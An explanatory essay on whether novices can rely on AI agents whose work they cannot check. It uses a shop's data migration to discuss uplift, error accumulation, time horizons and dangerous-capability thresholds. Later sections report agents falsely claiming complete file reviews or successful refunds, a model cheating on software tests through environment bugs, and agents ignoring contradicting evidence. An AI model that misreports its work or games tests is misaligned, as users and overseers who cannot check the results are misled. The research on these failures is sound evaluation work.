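# Novices supervising unreliable AI agents whose work they cannot check

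## The operator, the agent and the question of a limit

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and acting on the results. A chatbot asked how to set up a database gives instructions for someone to follow, while an agent opens the files, writes the code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, agents' tools include memory, a computer interface and web browsers, and users often set the goal in ordinary language. A person who cannot program can therefore ask an agent to write a program, or to do many other tasks.

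A novice operator is someone who directs an agent on a task they could neither do nor judge for themselves. Agents make mistakes, and a person with the right training can often spot a mistake and send the agent back to fix it, but a novice operator mostly can't. Do the agent's mistakes limit what a novice can achieve with it, and if so, for how long? The answer matters to anyone who hands technical work to an agent, and to anyone estimating how much damage an unskilled person with bad intentions could do with an agent's help.

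"Novice" here means someone who knows little about the task at hand, however clever or senior they are. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, uses the word in the same way. It classes an accountant who has never programmed in Python as an expert at a task if they know exactly which reconciliation rules the script must enforce and catch the case it gets wrong. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner.

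### Ten years of customer records

Suppose a shop owner who cannot program wants to move ten years of customer records to a new system. She gives the job to an agent, which does it in ten stages. It exports the old records, removes duplicates, designs the new tables, converts dates and phone numbers to a single format, and loads the customers. It then loads the orders and links each one to a customer, sets up staff logins, connects the till, schedules nightly backups, and switches the shop to the new system and wipes the old one. The agent then reports that the job is done.

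The owner opens the new screen, types in the name of a regular customer, and the right address comes up. She can't see that the agent merged the records of a father and son who share a name while removing duplicates, or that one year of orders never loaded because it was in an older file format. The backup job runs every night but writes files that nobody will be able to restore, and she won't find out until she needs one.

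A blank new screen would have been a visible failure, a wrong result that the operator can recognise as wrong without expertise. The missing year and the useless backups are silent failures, wrong results that show no sign of error that she can recognise. Whether a failure is visible or silent depends on who is looking. A database engineer would find both faults by counting the orders before and after the move and restoring a backup onto a spare machine. The owner can spot some faults too, because she knows her customers and would notice at once if her best one had vanished.

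In Anthropic's sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. This division of labour would still leave an owner without technical skill to make some technical decisions. To decide what counts as done in a data migration, she would have to know that a backup isn't finished until someone has restored it. The agent may not prompt her to ask, either. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) identifies five barriers for novice users, one of which is that agents act as if they have the user's complete trust.

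Both kinds of failure have happened in practice. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 publicly documented incidents, including 152 in which nobody noticed the error before it affected later steps or other people. In one, the agent of the app-building service Lovable wrote a login check with inverted logic, which admitted the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went out with the flaw. In another 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, as when a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. These counts include only failures that reached the public record, so they don't show how common either kind is in ordinary use.

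Wang and colleagues argue that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends heavily on how much the agent does between the points where the person gets involved. This suggests having the agent pause after every stage, which would help the shop owner at some stages but not all. A pause before the old system disappears is clearly worthwhile. A pause after stage three would mostly mean asking her to approve a table design she has no way to evaluate.

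### Uplift, and what it means to have the work done

Uplift is how much more likely a person is to succeed at a task with AI than without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define the harmful version as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. The measurement follows from the definition. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes exercises in which novices attempt a simulated sequence of steps with and without access to a model, and evaluators compare the success rates. If 2 shop owners in 100 could manage the migration with a manual and a search engine, and 60 in 100 can manage it with an agent, the uplift is 58 percentage points. (These numbers are invented, as are the others attached to the shop.)

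Much of the official language about uplift describes a model that teaches. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's threshold for weapons risk, which is based on "expert-level, interactive instruction" that would let a non-expert succeed reliably. A person who receives instruction still does the work themselves. They may be clumsy, but they go through every step, see some of the steps go wrong, and perhaps learn something.

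Execution uplift is the ability a person gains by having an agent do the work rather than explain how to do it. The person no longer needs the skill to do the work but still needs the skill to check it. The essay *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), on Schneier on Security, describes a much older version of this, in which "script kiddies" broke into computers with tools that other people had written and that they did not understand. According to the essay, skill and ability were the same thing for most of history, until computers separated them.

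An agent can now be far more capable than its operator, as work from the research organisation RAND shows. People using 2025 chatbots almost never solved the harder of RAND's hacking challenges. In a re-test reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found that an agent solved every challenge with little guidance, taking less than an hour on each.

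Suppose the shop owner's agent gets the whole migration right in 60 cases out of 100. An engineer who supervises it and repairs half of the other 40 ends up with 80 working systems. The owner cannot correct any errors, so she stays at 60. That 60% is the cap on uplift, which is the highest chance of success a novice operator can reach without being able to correct the agent's errors. Strictly speaking, it caps her chance of success, and the uplift is that figure minus her chance of succeeding alone. The two numbers are nearly the same for someone who had almost no chance of succeeding alone.

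An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. Time horizons on software tasks have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). But an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours still gets about half of eight-hour tasks wrong, and the owner of one finished task may have no idea whether it was done correctly.

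### Two claims about the limit

One claim is that unreliability holds novices back because they don't catch the errors an expert would. If the engineer and the owner use the same agent and it makes the same initial mistakes, the engineer finishes with more working systems. Rewording requests to the agent won't close the gap if the owner can't recognize a bad result.

*A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Potts and Sudhof used AI models to annotate ChatGPT conversations from May 2023 to July 2025. Among the users least practised with AI, 85.6% of failures were invisible, meaning that the conversation seemed to end well. Among the most practised users, the figure was 22.1%. The gap is somewhat smaller across all conversations, because the most practised users took on harder tasks and failed far more often (in 64% of conversations, against 24%).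 Invisible failures therefore occurred in about 21% of the least practised users' conversations and 14% of the most practised users'. Potts and Sudhof also measured skill with AI rather than knowledge of the subject, and they studied chats rather than ten-stage tasks.

Anthropic's figures are closer to this case. Sessions where the user seemed to be a novice at the task reached "verified" success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or better. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of novice sessions still reached verified success, compared with 15% of expert ones. Novices also abandoned 19% of troubled sessions with no code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. However, an AI model judged both expertise and success from the transcripts, and verification required hard evidence such as passing tests or committed code. Novices are less likely to ask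 for tests, so some of the gap in verified success may reflect missing evidence. On the looser measure of at least partial success, novices reached 77%, compared with 91–92% for the others. That measure can overstate success, because a silent failure can also look like success in a transcript.

Experts also don't always check an agent's work, and an engineer who skips the check does no better than the shop owner. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites earlier research in which cumbersome communication led users to put less effort into verifying the work, or to spend longer verifying it than doing the task would have taken.

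The opposing claim is that the limit is weak, or at least temporary. Many failures are obvious without training, such as a till that won't connect or a screen that stays blank. A second attempt costs little, since the agent doesn't charge like a contractor or tire of the job. Agents can also check their own work. An agent that counts the orders before and after, and test-restores its own backup, has done the engineer's checks even if the owner doesn't know such checks exist. If agents get better at this, the limit will rise without the owner learning anything.

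RAND's re-test supports this view, but a hacking challenge of that type ends when the agent finds a hidden piece of text, so success is unmistakable. Work on customer records has no such clear sign of success. Anthropic's data also supports the view. In sessions that produced code, people outside software occupations reached verified success 29% of the time, compared with 34% for people in them, and each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven points of the software group. This is good evidence that an agent can substitute for the ability to write code, but weaker evidence about novice operators, because a lawyer who builds a tool to check contracts knows what a bad contract looks like.

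Both sides can agree that today's agents err and that a competent supervisor helps. They disagree about what happens with the 40 migrations in 100 that go wrong. If 35 of those produce a blank screen, the owner sees it and starts again, and the limit is slight. If 35 of them open normally but are missing a year of orders, easy retries don't help her, because she has no reason to retry. At stage ten, even a blank screen comes too late if the agent has already wiped the old records.

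### Why assessors of dangerous capabilities need an answer

Companies that build the most capable models publish policies stating which capabilities would trigger extra safeguards, and many of those triggers refer to unskilled people. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry concerns meaningful help that enables "novice" actors to create known threats, as reproduced in the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. A novice there is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which is more than the shop owner has. This wording may change, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* likewise bases its weaponization thresholds on the level of uplift a model gives towards a threat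 scenario, and distinguishes high-skill from low-skill actors.

Developers' policies are often vague about who these people are. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reviews the policies of twelve developers. The policy from the company Magic describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and a million dollars' worth of computing. Others use labels such as "low-skilled" without defining them, and four describe no actor for either the weapons or the cyber domain. Even the more detailed descriptions mostly cover schooling and resources, which are at best a proxy for whether the person could tell a good result from a bad one.

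That gap can lead assessors to overstate or understate the risk. Evaluators sometimes give an agent many attempts at a task and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. Zhang asks whether five attempts or a hundred better reflects the time and money an actor has. Someone also has to recognise which attempt worked. If one run in a hundred succeeds, an expert who can identify it has what they wanted, but a novice who can't tell the runs apart and has no automatic test has to pick at random, with a 1% chance of being right. An assessor who credits that novice with the agent's best performance overstates the risk, in this example by a factor of a hundred.

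Assuming that an expert must always be on hand leads to the opposite error, understating what a novice can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* described agents that lost track of their progress and failed to recover from simple errors without human help, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. Early in the year, a reader might reasonably have concluded that an unskilled attacker would gain little from such an agent. UK AISI has since recorded a model that, starting from access already gained, completed both of AISI's simulated attacks on small, undefended company networks in some attempts.

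The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) proposes that evaluations separately measure finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure, and report separate results for different groups of users. The shop owner and the engineer differ most in their ability to recover from failure, and a single success rate hides this difference. An agent that succeeds in 60% of runs with an expert stepping in gets the same score as one that succeeds in 60% of runs alone, but a novice could expect that result only from the second.

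## How errors accumulate over a long task

The migration of the shop's customer records has ten stages, and the agent can make a mistake at any of them. If it gets each stage right 90% of the time, the chance that it gets all ten right is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. The agent from the earlier example, which completes 60 migrations in 100 correctly, has to get each stage right about 95% of the time.

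If a task has N necessary steps, and the agent gets each one right with probability p regardless of how the others went, it completes the task correctly with probability p^N. A step is necessary if getting it wrong spoils the result. The formula also assumes that no one, including the agent, goes back to fix mistakes. Under these assumptions, an agent that is 99% reliable per step has less than a 50% chance of an error-free run once the task reaches 69 steps.

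Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the longest task an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s:

N = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s at 50%, an agent that is right 99% of the time per step can complete about 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time can complete about 693. Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests on short tasks can make progress look slower than it is, since a gain in accuracy of less than one percentage point per step can multiply the length of task an agent can complete by ten. The shop owner also learns little if she tries an agent on five small jobs and all five go well, because an agent that is right only 90% of the time passes that trial 59% of the time.

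The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much the owner's lack of skill lowers the chance of success. An engineer who watches every stage and fixes half of the bad ones raises the success rate from 90% to 95% per stage, and from 35% to 60% for the whole migration. Over twenty stages the figures would be 12% and 36%, so the engineer's chance of success would be about three times the owner's, compared with less than twice on the shorter job.

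The stages of a real task are rarely equally reliable. If nine of the ten go right 99% of the time and the last only half the time, the migration succeeds 46% of the time, and nearly all the risk comes from that last stage. An engineer might guess which stage is the unreliable one, but the owner would have trouble doing so.

### A half-life for agents

Few real tasks come with a list of steps to count, so time horizons measure a task's length by the time a skilled person would need. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the nonprofit pays professionals to attempt a set of mostly software tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent on each task, usually six times, and reads the horizon off a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time.

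*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simple explanation for how agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. It suggests that an agent's hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task given no failure so far, is roughly constant for each minute the task would take a human. Success would then decline with task length like radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon as the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. An agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed on half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

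This is the p^N formula without having to define a step. An hour's work carries the same risk whether it is described as one task or as six ten-minute tasks, because the risk depends only on the total time. This also explains why an agent with a one-day horizon can't necessarily do two days' work by doing a day's work twice. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

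Ord's model predicts how much shorter a task has to be for an agent to complete it more reliably. If an agent has an 80% chance of getting through each of three equal stretches of a task, it has about a 51% chance of getting through all three. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time, should therefore be about a third (0.322) of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, METR had measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. That ratio is about a quarter, which Ord thought was within the margin of error.

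Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, fitted a constant hazard much less well. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, in The Decoder, reported that in December 2025 METR put the model at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success but only 27 minutes for 80%. A constant hazard would have given about 93 minutes for 80%. People didn't fit a constant hazard either. In METR's data they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which under a constant hazard implies about 6% at twelve hours, but they managed more than 20%. Ord thought people might be better at correcting their earlier mistakes.

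### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, the standard next step up in complexity. It has one extra parameter, k:

chance of success at length t = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The parameter s sets how long a task the agent can manage, and k sets how the hazard changes during the task. If k is 1, the hazard is constant, as in Ord's first model. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and if k is above 1, it rises. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Newer AI models had longer horizons but nearly the same k as older ones.

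A falling hazard sounds like good news, and on long tasks it is. With k at 0.6, an agent has a 35% chance on a task twice as long as its 50% horizon, where a constant hazard would give 25%. Anyone who needs reliability does worse, though, because more of the failures come early and even short tasks go wrong fairly often. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the two versions of the formula give these task lengths:

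| Chance of success required | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |

METR uses a third curve, the log-logistic, which fits the data about as well as the Weibull. Yet the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull but concludes that 99% horizons, which much useful work depends on, are deeply uncertain.

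Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects to a different part of this reasoning. A horizon curve compares short tasks with different, longer ones. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent and half are hard. In each hour of work, the agent has a constant 10% chance of failing on an easy task and a constant 90% chance on a hard one. It will succeed on 50% of one-hour tasks, 41% of two-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. If all the tasks were alike, a constant hazard would give 50%, 25% and 6%. The curve makes the agent look safer the longer it works, although its hazard is constant within each task. The agent almost never completes a hard four-hour task, so nearly all its successes at that length are on easy tasks.

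Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper, and Zhao proves that it applies to the curves people have been fitting. Under a standard statistical model of tasks that differ in difficulty, a Weibull fit with k = 0.6 shows only that k within the tasks is 0.6 or more. The hazard within each task could therefore be falling, constant or rising, and more data of the same kind would not show which. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard within each one, the fitted k was still about 0.53.

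An agent's reliability can vary a lot between tasks of similar length. METR estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take an expert about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A "50% chance" therefore often means that the operator doesn't know which kind of task she has, and rerunning a task that the agent always fails won't help.

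To examine the hazard within tasks, Zhao compares repeated runs of the same task. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the agent succeeds twice in a row on 81% of the easy one-hour tasks and 1% of the hard ones, or 41% overall. This equals its success rate on a single attempt at a two-hour task. A constant hazard produces this match, because doing one task twice then carries the same risk as doing a task twice as long. The single long task would be safer than the two short ones if the hazard fell during a task, and riskier if it rose.

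Zhao ran this comparison on two overlapping public releases of METR's run-by-run records. No model showed a clearly falling hazard. When Zhao used only pairs of runs that METR had launched at different times, the results pointed to a rising hazard for all five of the strongest models in the older release, and for three of the five models in the newer release that allowed this comparison. But when Zhao used all pairs of runs and kept only tasks on which METR had timed people, the results did not point to a rising hazard for any of the ten strongest models in the newer release.

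These results depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm. Repeated runs of the same task have to be independent, and if they tend to fail for a shared reason, the test is biased towards finding a rising hazard. The mix of easy and hard tasks has to be the same at every length, and METR's curve has to have the right shape. A long task also has to behave like a short one that continues for longer, which nobody can check because METR never observes the same task at two lengths. If this assumption is wrong, the apparent rise might only mean that the difficulty of tasks for agents grows faster than the time people need to complete them. Zhao also cautions that failing to detect a falling hazard is not evidence against one. AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code, though Zhao reports checking the proofs and results personally.

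Nobody can yet tell the shop owner whether an agent that has completed eight stages without a mistake is more or less likely to make one at the ninth.

### A job that has to work the first time

METR last added a new model to its tracker on 8 May 2026. The model was an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Its 80% horizon is about 4 hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026).

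Longer horizons are hard to measure. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable, and only five of the 228 tasks in its set were that long. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment so often that its estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted those runs. METR didn't endorse any of these figures.

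METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal doesn't give a success rate, but METR's headline figures normally refer to a 50% success rate. The gains are clearest where a program can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

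Suppose the shop's migration would take a skilled engineer 16 hours. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has a 50% chance of getting it right, equivalent to about a 93% chance at each of the ten stages. If the owner wants an 80% chance of success, she has to limit the agent to jobs of about four hours. Splitting the migration into four four-hour pieces wouldn't give her that, because if each piece has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is 41%. Splitting it would help only if someone checked each piece before the next one began.

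An 80% success rate is also a low standard for the only copy of a shop's customer records. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could skew the results. Using his first model, Ord estimated that if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach a given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. If they double every 3.6 months, the delay would be a little under two years, or about three years with k at 0.6. These estimates assume that the curve keeps the same shape as agents improve.

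The shop's job is probably messier than METR's tasks, too. METR chooses self-contained, precisely specified tasks that a program can score, and it has found that agents do worse on messier ones. Naam compares METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about work inside their own companies, where the 80% horizon was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

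Part of this gap arises because METR times professionals who are new to each task, like a new contractor. Someone who knows the system might need as little as a tenth of the time, so the same job can count as several hours on METR's scale and well under an hour on a company's. But Naam puts the gap at 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google, using horizons extrapolated from a general index of model capability, so a tenfold difference in human speed wouldn't account for all of it. The company figures also come from skilled staff who know what to ask for, and a novice who writes a vague request may do worse.

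### When agents recover, and when errors lead to more errors

Agents fix some of their own mistakes, although the p^N formula assumes that nobody does. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper in which METR introduced time horizons, attributes their growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. If the program that loads the orders stops with an error message, the agent can read the message, correct the program and run it again. The stage then counts as a success, so an agent that repairs some of its errors raises its p, just as the watching engineer did.

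Other runs go worse than the formula predicts, and an experiment by Sinha and colleagues suggests one reason. They gave language models a list of common five-letter words with a number attached to each, and asked for a running total as the words came in one at a time. The task needed no outside knowledge or planning. Nearly all the models got the first sum right, but even the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a steady 99% accuracy per turn would take 69 turns to reach that failure rate.

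Accuracy per turn dropped as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers. When they filled the record with correct answers, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100, so the length of the record was not the main problem for those models. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted instead, the lower accuracy at turn 100 fell, an effect they call self-conditioning. Their explanation is that training a model to predict text also teaches it to continue whatever pattern it sees, including mistakes. Making the models larger didn't remove the effect.

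Models trained to reason at length before they answer largely avoided self-conditioning. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 stayed accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. In a related test that gave all the words at once, GPT-5 could add up the values of 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, while the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, reached 432. The leading agents of 2026 run on reasoning models, so self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem for them than it was for ordinary models in 2025. However, adding up numbers is very different from migrating a database. Sinha and colleagues found self-conditioning in some more realistic agent tests, but they describe good performance on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

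Self-conditioning matters on tasks that can survive small errors. It can't lower p^N, because it begins only after an error, and under that formula one error already means the task has failed. For example, an agent may misname a column, notice, and correct it without harming the result. But the error stays in its working record, and if the model is prone to self-conditioning, each such error makes a more serious one more likely and recovery harder.

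### Faults that enter early and stay

An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some files. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use this case to show how a run can fail without any single step looking like a familiar kind of error. (They are a different team from the Wang, Zhu and colleagues who classified public incidents.)

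Their own study covers 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents divide up a task and pass messages to one another. For each run, they looked for the earliest fault that led to the final failure. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through. In the migration, that would be stage two, where the agent merged the father and son, and the eight later stages would build on the mistake. The most common faults were wrong decisions made with adequate information (42%) and fabrications (26%), in which an agent stated a fact it had never looked up or claimed a check it had never carried out.

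The early median could mean that the hazard falls as a task goes on, or it could come from agents repeating themselves once they are in trouble, and the study can't distinguish between the two. If the hazard were constant, half of the failed runs on a task at the agent's 50% horizon would go wrong in the first 42% of the task. But agents in trouble often loop, which lengthens the run and makes a fault appear earlier as a share of it.

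In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), the agents saw the evidence but didn't act on it. They never mentioned it in 41 runs, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and in 34 runs the agents responded to one, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the error. Typically the agents changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it.

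That 88% comes only from runs that failed. Wang and colleagues' sample excluded any run in which an agent noticed the contradiction, fixed the error and succeeded, so the figure doesn't show how often agents ignore contrary evidence overall. An AI model, Claude, also did all the annotation, and no human re-annotated a sample to test agreement. People had already marked the decisive mistake in the 88 runs, which provides a partial check. Claude's choice fell within one step of theirs in 59% of cases, and it was later than theirs in only 11 runs.

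The agents weren't entirely responsible for some of the failures. In one of the systems, a model provider's content filter crashed the lead agent in 26 of the 58 runs in the full collection, and in 25 of those the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. Systems that pass work between several agents may also fail differently from a single agent working for a shop owner, but Wang and colleagues cite separate research on 1,794 runs of coding agents in which the first error also tended to come early and its symptoms much later.

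Backups of the agent's progress would have solved only some of these problems. By Claude's assessment, returning the agents to their state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, and the agents would have repeated it. If the owner's agent has decided that two customers with the same name must be one person, it will merge the father and son again even if she restores yesterday's records and starts over.

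## False reports of success and failures that give no sign

When the migration ends, the shop owner has only the new screen and the agent's closing message to go by. The message would be enough if agents always reported their work accurately. Suppose one year of orders fails to load. The agent might honestly report that it couldn't read an older file format and that those orders are missing, in which case the owner can look for someone who knows the format. Or it might report a false success, claiming that the task is done when it is not, by writing that all ten years of orders are in the new system.

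An overclaim is a report of work that the agent's own record shows it did not do. If the agent writes that it test-restored a backup but its record contains no such test, that is an overclaim even if the backups work. The agent could merge the father's and son's entries without overclaiming if it compared them, found the same name and address, and concluded that they were one person. Its report that it removed the duplicates would then match its record, but the result would still be wrong.

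Strictly speaking, a report based on an honest mistake is also a false success, but catching it takes a different check. Someone who compared the closing message with the agent's record would find the untested backup, but they would have to look at the customer data to find the merged customers. The owner will probably do neither, so a false success, an overclaim and an honest mistake all look to her like a finished job.

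### Reviews of files that nobody opened

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often agents overclaim when nothing prevents them from doing the work. Their test suite, OverclaimBench, has five tasks that each ask an agent to go through a collection of files and write a one-page brief. In one, the agent plans a software team's next round of work from 519 documents, and in another it vets 240 mathematical proofs. In each of the other three, it reviews a code repository of 100 to 221 files for security problems or readiness for release. The tools all work, and every commercial model tested can take in any one of the collections whole. The prompts also ask the agent to explain how it scoped its review, so an agent that skipped something has an obvious place to mention it.

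Smyth and colleagues tested eight commercial models in their makers' coding tools, and four models with downloadable weights in Anthropic's tool, Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. In 774 of these (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unread. It falsely reported a complete review in 409 of the 774, didn't mention the unread files in 213, and disclosed them in 152. Smyth and colleagues count the first two groups, 80.4% of the reports on incomplete reviews, as misleading.

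The rate was above half for every model, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Models misled in different ways. Opus 5 admitted the gap in 25 runs and falsely claimed a complete review in the other 36. Grok 4.6 left the gap out in 54 runs and made an explicit false claim in only 8. A person reading a brief that admits no gap can't tell whether there was one. An admission appeared in 152 runs, and in the other 988 the agent had seen something from every file only 366 times (37%).

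OverclaimBench counts a file as read if the agent's tools returned even one line that appears in no other file. The 67.9% figure is hard to dispute under such a lenient test, because an agent that fails it saw nothing distinctive from at least one file. But the figure also understates how much the agents skipped. They read every distinctive line in only 19.3% of runs, and in 17.8% of the runs that passed, they had read less than half of the lines. An agent that saw only one such line from each file could claim to have read everything carefully, and the test would not count this as an overclaim. The test also doesn't show that skipping a file was a mistake, since a targeted search can be a sensible way to review a large collection, but it is wrong to tell the reader that the search was a full review.

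To find out whether the skipped files mattered, Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four defects in each collection. One was a backup job that reports success while failing, the same fault as in the shop's new system. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had seen something from every file. This is probably because they hadn't read the relevant lines. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. The comparison pools tasks of different difficulty, so the mix of tasks may explain part of the gap. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more (76.8%), but their readers knew not to rely on the review.

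Even agents that opened every file missed 32.4% of the defects. In a separate check, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs that approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. Smyth and colleagues suggest, only as an interpretation, that the model may have reconstructed a familiar proof instead of checking the one in the file. An agent that works like this could produce a wrong result with no sign in its record that it skipped anything.

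Smyth and colleagues warn against applying these rates to all agent tasks. They made the reviews demanding, with large collections and evidence spread across files, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce overclaiming. They developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models, and they used another AI model to sort the reports into categories. All five tasks involve reading and reporting, whereas a migration also changes data, which leaves traces that someone could check.

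In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents, which are additional agents that take on parts of a job. Requiring them raised the share of planted defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. It also reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, although the share of these with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Among all reports that admitted no gap, the share based on at least a glance at every file therefore rose from 48% to 69%. A novice would be better off with the subagents, although an incomplete review would be less likely to come with a warning.

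### Failed runs that end in a claim of success

OverclaimBench shows whether agents did the work they reported, while *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines whether the task succeeded. Most of the evidence comes from tau2-bench, a test in which agents handle requests from simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. A program compares the final state of the system with the correct one. In one kind of failure, the agent tells a customer it has processed a $686 refund, but the database has no record of it.

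Advani collected 9,876 runs by models from eight families, of which 1,730 had failed. Agents claimed success in 45% of the failed runs on airline tasks and about 48% of those on retail tasks, but only 3% of those on telecoms tasks. In the rest, they admitted that they couldn't complete the task or ended with an ambiguous message. Advani classified the messages automatically by their wording, and the classifications matched human labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

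In the telecoms tasks, the simulated customer could also act on the system and check its state, for example by looking at their own phone. An independent check like this may discourage false success, or expose it early enough for the agent to correct itself. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because telecoms was the only domain where the customer could check, it had just 15 false successes, and it differed from the other domains in more than one way.

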